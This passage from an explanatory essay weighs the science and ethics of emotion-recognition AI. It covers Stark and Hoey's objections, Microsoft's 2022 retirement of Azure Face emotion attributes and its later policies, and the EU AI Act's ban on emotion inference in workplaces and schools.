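*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* describes a later experiment in which actors posed in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise produced even moderately reliable and specific facial expressions. Viewers also judged the photographs differently once they knew the scenario. Actors' poses are not the same as felt emotion, but if anything one would expect actors to make the standard faces more often than other people.

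### What psychologists and engineers reply

Defenders of Basic Emotion Theory can reply that they never expected every angry person to scowl. In their view, expressions vary around a typical pattern, and people also hide their feelings, follow local rules about showing them, and express them in regional "dialects". Two researchers sympathetic to the theory, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with an emotion.

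This is a fair defence of the theory, but it barely helps software that analyses only faces. If an employee smiles at a rude customer because the job requires it, the software would need information about the job to interpret the smile. The more the theory relies on rules and habits to explain unexpected expressions, the less a developer can infer from the face alone.

Keltner and three colleagues, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy, took a more ambitious position in an article accompanying the review. According to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of both articles, they argue that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body, in ways that vary with culture and situation. They agree that studying six emotions in the face alone is not enough, but they expect large datasets and machine learning to reveal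 the fuller pattern. Barrett and colleagues also want large studies that combine many signals with context, so the two groups disagree less about research methods than about what the research will find.

Multimodal AI is the best technical answer to Stark and Hoey. Current models can take in video, speech and text together, so they can use much of the context that a face classifier ignores. Developers still need ground truth, meaning correct answers to test the models against. They usually ask people what they feel, but people are sometimes unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. A system that could predict people's own reports in ordinary life would still be accurate enough for many purposes, and Stark and Hoey's doubts about ground truth would then matter much less in practice.

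Researchers who build emotion AI have also proposed ethical rules for it. Ong (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, expects such systems to come and divides responsibility for them between developers and the organisations that use them. Developers would have to prove that a system works, which would rule out a product that reported anger whenever someone scowled. The organisations would answer for the data they collect and the decisions they make. Mohammad (2021), a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, wrote an "ethics sheet" for the field to encourage more responsible research and use.

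### Which objections survive better accuracy?

*Labels and Emotions* treats scientific validity as a precondition for judging how anyone should use emotion recognition. That seems right for a school or court deciding whether to trust a score. But some of Stark and Hoey's objections do not depend on whether the score is correct.

One problem, Stark and Hoey argue in their 2019 abstract, is that people have to adjust their attitudes to fit a supposedly objective measure of emotion. They also object that the measure is incomplete and artificial. A better system would answer that objection, but people would still have to adjust to it. For example, a call-centre worker whose pay depends on a warmth score has to seem warm. If the software could tell a real smile from a forced one, a forced smile would no longer be enough.

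Stark and Hoey also object that companies do research on human subjects without treating it as such. A university psychologist testing how messages affect people's moods would normally need ethical approval and the participants' consent. A company can run a similar test on its users, often without their knowledge. This objection applies however accurate the software is, though asking for consent would largely meet it. Users' lack of awareness also limits the objection about prescription, because people cannot deliberately perform for software if they do not know it is scoring them.

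Stark and Hoey's comparison of emotion AI with physiognomy depends more on error. Physiognomists claimed to read lasting character from the body, while an emotion may pass in seconds. The comparison is therefore unfair when a system correctly detects a moment of anger. It fits much better when an employer treats a scowl in an interview as evidence of a hostile personality. Stark and Hoey cite guidelines for emotion AI that warn against a similar inference, since past expression does not always predict future feeling.

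Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, accepts that technical progress may fix emotion AI's poor predictions, but argues that accurate predictions would let others manipulate people and restrict their agency, because emotions play a part in how people reason. Stark and Hoey have a related worry that, if emotions help people decide what is right, companies that shape emotional expression could gradually replace their users' values with their own.

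Accurate systems can also penalise people for emotions they have good reason to feel. If a customer insults a call-centre worker, the software may correctly detect the worker's anger and lower the warmth score used to set their pay. Philosophers use the term affective injustice for wrongs done to people as emotional beings, and this seems a clear case. A rule against using such scores to set pay would help the worker, but a better sensor would not.

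Objections like these support limits on particular uses more clearly than a complete ban. Stark told Yin in 2021 that he wanted policymakers and technologists to restrict emotion recognition to "extremely narrow and tailored cases, if they're used at all". Stark and Hoey's 2019 abstract suggests one possible case, assistants for people with dementia, on which they based some of their recommendations. Stark and Hutson later rejected assistive uses, which would seem to rule out even these assistants.

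## What did Microsoft withdraw in 2022, and did it follow Stark's reasoning?

On 21 June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new Azure Face customers seven attributes inferred from faces: emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft kept selling facial recognition but made customers apply for it. Its reasons for dropping emotion inference overlap with Stark and Hoey's, but it did not accept Stark's view that facial recognition is harmful by its nature.

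### What stopped and what stayed

The seven attributes were half of the fourteen that developers could request in 2019. Sarah Bird, a product manager, announced Microsoft's decision, which left basic face detection open to everyone. Developers can still find the faces in a picture and check its blur and exposure, the angle of each head, and whether anyone is wearing glasses, which helps them reject photographs too poor to use.

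Microsoft put verification and identification under a policy called Limited Access. From the day of the announcement, new customers had to apply, and existing customers would lose access after 30 June 2023 unless Microsoft had approved their use. Under its terms, Microsoft limits the service to companies that work directly with one of its account teams and requires applicants to choose from a list of permitted uses.

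That list is fairly long. Under Microsoft's current customer guide, a business may check someone's identity, open doors for staff, catch a blocked user trying to sign up again, or search a film archive for a face. A government may look for missing people or help prosecute a suspect already in custody. Identity checks, which Stark had likened to heating homes with plutonium, are near the top.

Since June 2020, Microsoft had refused to sell facial recognition to US police departments until regulation was stronger. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, told The New York Times in 2022 that the company had considered selling to police in states with laws on facial recognition but had decided against it for now. Her interview appears in Jordan News' *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for ‘responsible AI’* (2022).

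Microsoft also kept the seven attributes for its own use in accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes a phone camera's view to blind people.

### Was the software fit for purpose?

Microsoft tied the decision to its *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, the internal rules for building AI that Microsoft (2022) made public at the same time. One of its goals is that a system should be "fit for purpose", meaning that it gives a valid solution to the problem it is designed to solve. The team behind a system has to do the following:

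1. Write down what concept each model's output should represent, and how well it does so.
2. Set pass marks for performance and errors, and test the system against them.
3. Give customers evidence that the system works for each intended use.
4. If the evidence turns against a use, withdraw the claim and tell current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

Suppose Azure Face returns 0.9 for anger. If the team takes this to mean that onlookers would call the face angry, it can test the score against onlookers' labels, and the score may well pass. The score is unlikely to pass as a measure of whether the person is angry, because angry people usually don't scowl. An employer watching a job interview wants to know whether the applicant is angry, and Fortune (2022) noted that companies had used such technology to monitor job applicants.

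Step 1 resembles Stark and Hoey's demand that developers justify the signals they use as proxies for emotion. Microsoft's explanation also resembles theirs. In a post accompanying the Standard, Microsoft reported that experts "inside and outside the company" had cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across uses, regions and demographic groups, and heightened privacy concerns. Crampton told The New York Times that there was also a bigger question about whether facial expressions reliably indicate what someone feels.

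Microsoft withdrew the other six attributes because it worried that customers could use them to stereotype people or unfairly refuse them a service. Validity doesn't explain the decision, since software can usually tell, for example, whether a man has a beard. Crampton also said that the gender classifier offered only two options, which was "not consistent with our values".

The exception for Seeing AI may be justified, although it looks inconsistent because a blind user would get the same unreliable guess about a friend's feelings as anyone else. That user may only want to know what a sighted person would notice, which is what software trained on onlookers' labels predicts. A score can therefore be suitable for this purpose even if it shouldn't be used for hiring.

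| Issue | Microsoft in 2022 | Stark |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of emotion | Experts don't agree on one | With Hoey: developers have to pick a theory, and the choice affects the result |
| Reading emotion from faces | The link does not generalise across uses, regions and groups | With Hoey: doubts that software can establish the truth about emotion |
| Facial recognition | Sell it to approved customers for approved uses | Ban it for almost all practical purposes |
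| Unequal error rates | Collect better data and give customers tools to test for bias | Fixing errors does not meet the main objection |
| Accessibility | Keep the attributes for tools such as Seeing AI | Open to regulated recognition devices in 2019; against assistive uses, with Hutson, in 2022 |

Microsoft and Stark differ most over facial recognition. Bird treated its problems as ones that engineers and customers could reduce. She announced a tool that warns when a photograph is too dark or blurred to match reliably, because Microsoft had found that poor pictures caused some of the errors people had first blamed on bias. She accepted that poor pictures can be more common in some demographic groups. If Stark is right, improving the photographs does not make facial recognition any more acceptable.

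### Did Stark influence the decision?

Stark did influence the Standard, but through different work. In December 2022 Microsoft published a reference guide to the academic research that had shaped the Standard. The guide includes a 2020 paper in which Michael Madaio, Stark, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach designed a fairness checklist with people who build AI. According to Microsoft, many elements of that checklist became requirements of the Standard.

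The guide lists neither the plutonium essay nor the paper with Hoey. This is only weak evidence that they had no influence, because the guide lists no research on emotion recognition, not even the review by Barrett and colleagues. Microsoft also describes the guide as "by no means exhaustive" and has not named the experts it consulted on emotion.

The dates don't show whether Microsoft followed Stark's reasoning. Microsoft had been reviewing the science of emotion recognition since at least 2021, according to Reuters' *Microsoft stops selling emotion-reading tech, limits face recognition* (2022). Stark and Hoey's full paper came out in March 2021, so Microsoft's reviewers could have read it. They could also have read the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues, which quoted Microsoft's marketing. Microsoft's point about generalising across regions and groups is very close to a question in that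 review.

Kate Crawford, a senior principal researcher at Microsoft, also criticised emotion recognition tools, both in TIME and in The Guardian. She told The Guardian that the idea of seeing feelings in a face was "deeply flawed", as quoted in WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Executive Says AI Facial Recognition Cannot Detect Human Emotion*. She was still at the company during its review, whereas Stark had left. But she described the research wing as separate from product development, so her freedom to criticise the product doesn't show that the product team listened.

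A third possible influence is *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, a 2021 paper by Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues. Seven of its nine authors were from Microsoft, and Rosalind Picard was one of the two outsiders. Hernandez and colleagues observed that people who don't know the technology's limits now use tools once reserved for experts, and proposed 12 guidelines for reducing the risks. What Microsoft did was closer to their approach than to Stark's. It objected to "open-ended API access", which let any developer call the function for any purpose, but kept the capability where it controlled the use.

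Microsoft also had commercial and political reasons to act. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told The New York Times that companies may have realised that some of these systems are not very valuable. Microsoft could not say how many customers used the features. Reuters reported that Google had blocked 13 planned emotions from its own tool in a similar review and was reconsidering four existing ones, including joy and sorrow. Google was considering a system that would report a frown without naming an emotion. Two competitors reaching similar conclusions at about the same time suggests that the criticism had spread well beyond any one author.

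Stark was most likely one of several critics whose arguments Microsoft's reviewers encountered. No public evidence shows that his work changed the outcome for Azure Face.

### Emotion inference outside Azure Face

Andrew McStay, of the Emotional AI Lab, thought the announcement was much narrower than the headlines suggested. In McStay (2022), *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, he pointed out that the retirement applied only to Azure Face, and that a promise to "carefully analyze" other emotion systems was much weaker than a promise to stop building them. He suspected that dropping a faulty product that was damaging its reputation had been easy for Microsoft and in its interest.

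McStay gave two examples of what remained. A 2020 Microsoft patent describes a system that scores meetings using participants' expressions, bodily states and behaviour, along with room conditions such as temperature and noise. A research project called AffectiveSpotlight analyses the faces of an online audience and shows the speaker the most expressive people. Neither example proves that Microsoft was selling such a product, since companies patent and test many things they never release.

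Video Indexer, which Microsoft does sell, is stronger evidence. Microsoft's *Transparency note for Azure Video Indexer* describes a feature that detects joy, sadness, anger and fear from the transcript of a recording. Words give more context than a still image of a face, but they can also mislead, since people can say "great" when they are furious.

McStay wanted all of Microsoft to stop processing data about emotion, except in software that copies a user's expression onto an avatar without labelling or storing it. The New York privacy group S.T.O.P. (2022) welcomed the retirement but complained that Microsoft still sold a police surveillance product called the Domain Awareness System.

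Microsoft has since answered part of McStay's objection. Its earlier *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* barred customers from inferring emotion from facial expressions or movements. In 2025 Microsoft replaced it with a single code for all its enterprise AI services. In the April 2025 version, Microsoft forbids customers to infer emotional states from any "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics", and gives speech patterns as an example. A call centre therefore can't use Azure to score the anger in its workers' voices. But the rule does not commit Microsoft to stop its own research or product development.

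### What Azure Face offers now

Microsoft's current documents are inconsistent about what it has retired. According to *What is the Azure Face service?*, only emotion and gender are retired. Age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup are "limited", and a customer with a responsible use for them can email the Azure Face team. Microsoft still describes all seven in its customer guide as retired from general use and reserved for selected accessibility tools.

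The softer version fits the 2025 code, which bars customers from inferring someone's gender or specific age but allows age ranges, hair colour and the position of the mouth. A customer may be able to detect that someone is smiling, but is not allowed to infer that the person is happy. This distinction is sensible, although it relies on customers not to make that inference themselves. Google had considered a similar one.

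Microsoft has also eased access to recognition in one respect. Since April 2023, approved software vendors have been able to give their clients digital tokens for restricted Face features, according to Microsoft's release notes. Those clients don't have to go through formal approval, so Microsoft relies on the vendors to supervise them.

Most of the recent development has gone into liveness detection, which Microsoft made generally available in January 2025. It checks that the camera is pointed at a real person rather than a printed photograph, a recording or a mask. This strengthens the kind of identity check that Stark thought unnecessary, and partly addresses the worry that an impostor could use someone's picture from social media.

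### Will Microsoft's general-purpose models read emotions?

Emotion inference is harder to withdraw from general-purpose models. Azure Face had a separate emotion function that Microsoft could switch off. A model that answers questions about pictures has no such function, because describing an angry-looking face is part of its general ability to describe pictures.

Microsoft's main solution is to blur the faces first. De Angeli (2025), a developer, complained in May 2025 in *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred* that two OpenAI models on Azure could not describe a facial expression, although the same models could on OpenAI's own service. A Microsoft moderator replied that the failure was expected, because Azure blurs faces before the model processes the image.

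Azure Content Understanding, a service that uses generative models to extract information from documents, pictures and recordings, blurs faces by default, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions*. With Microsoft's approval, a customer can turn off the blurring and get written descriptions of facial hair, facial expression and whether someone is smiling or frowning. The service can also name celebrities.

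The code of conduct still forbids approved customers to infer emotions. But a model that writes free text can easily go from describing a face as "frowning" to calling the person "annoyed", and the code has no rule for where description ends and inference begins. In 2022 Microsoft could enforce its decision by deleting a function, but for approved customers enforcement now depends more on contracts and supervision, which are harder for an outsider to check.

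### How the law compares

When Microsoft made its decision, the European Union was still drafting its AI Act. McStay noted that early drafts classed emotion inference at work and in education as high risk. The final Act went further and, since 2 February 2025, has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

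The ban covers inference from biometric data, such as faces and voices. An employer may not score workers' faces for anger, but the ban does not cover software that analyses only the words in a transcript. Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high risk, which means extra duties but no general ban. The Act would not forbid a shop to analyse its customers' faces for signs of annoyance, but Microsoft's code of conduct would if the shop used Azure.

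In the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers give two main reasons for the ban. They doubt the scientific basis of emotion recognition, partly because expressions vary across cultures and situations, as Microsoft had also argued. They also point to the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students. The second reason is closer to the objections from Stark and Hoey that would still apply if the technology became more accurate, since a worker can't easily refuse a manager's software.

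The EU's AI Act stops far short of Stark's position on facial recognition. It bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and abduction victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. One-to-one identity checks remain legal. The Act also bans software that sorts people by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, which covers part of what Stark and Hutson call physiognomic AI. Microsoft included a similar ban in its 2025 code, which it designed to fit better with laws such as the AI Act.

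Other governments have expanded police use. In August 2025 the British government announced ten more vans equipped with live facial recognition for seven police forces. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement began using a phone app that year to identify people from photographs taken in the street. Microsoft's code forbids law enforcement agencies anywhere to use its services for this kind of real-time identification with mobile cameras, but the code does not bind other suppliers. Brad Smith cited this limit in 2018 as a reason for regulation.
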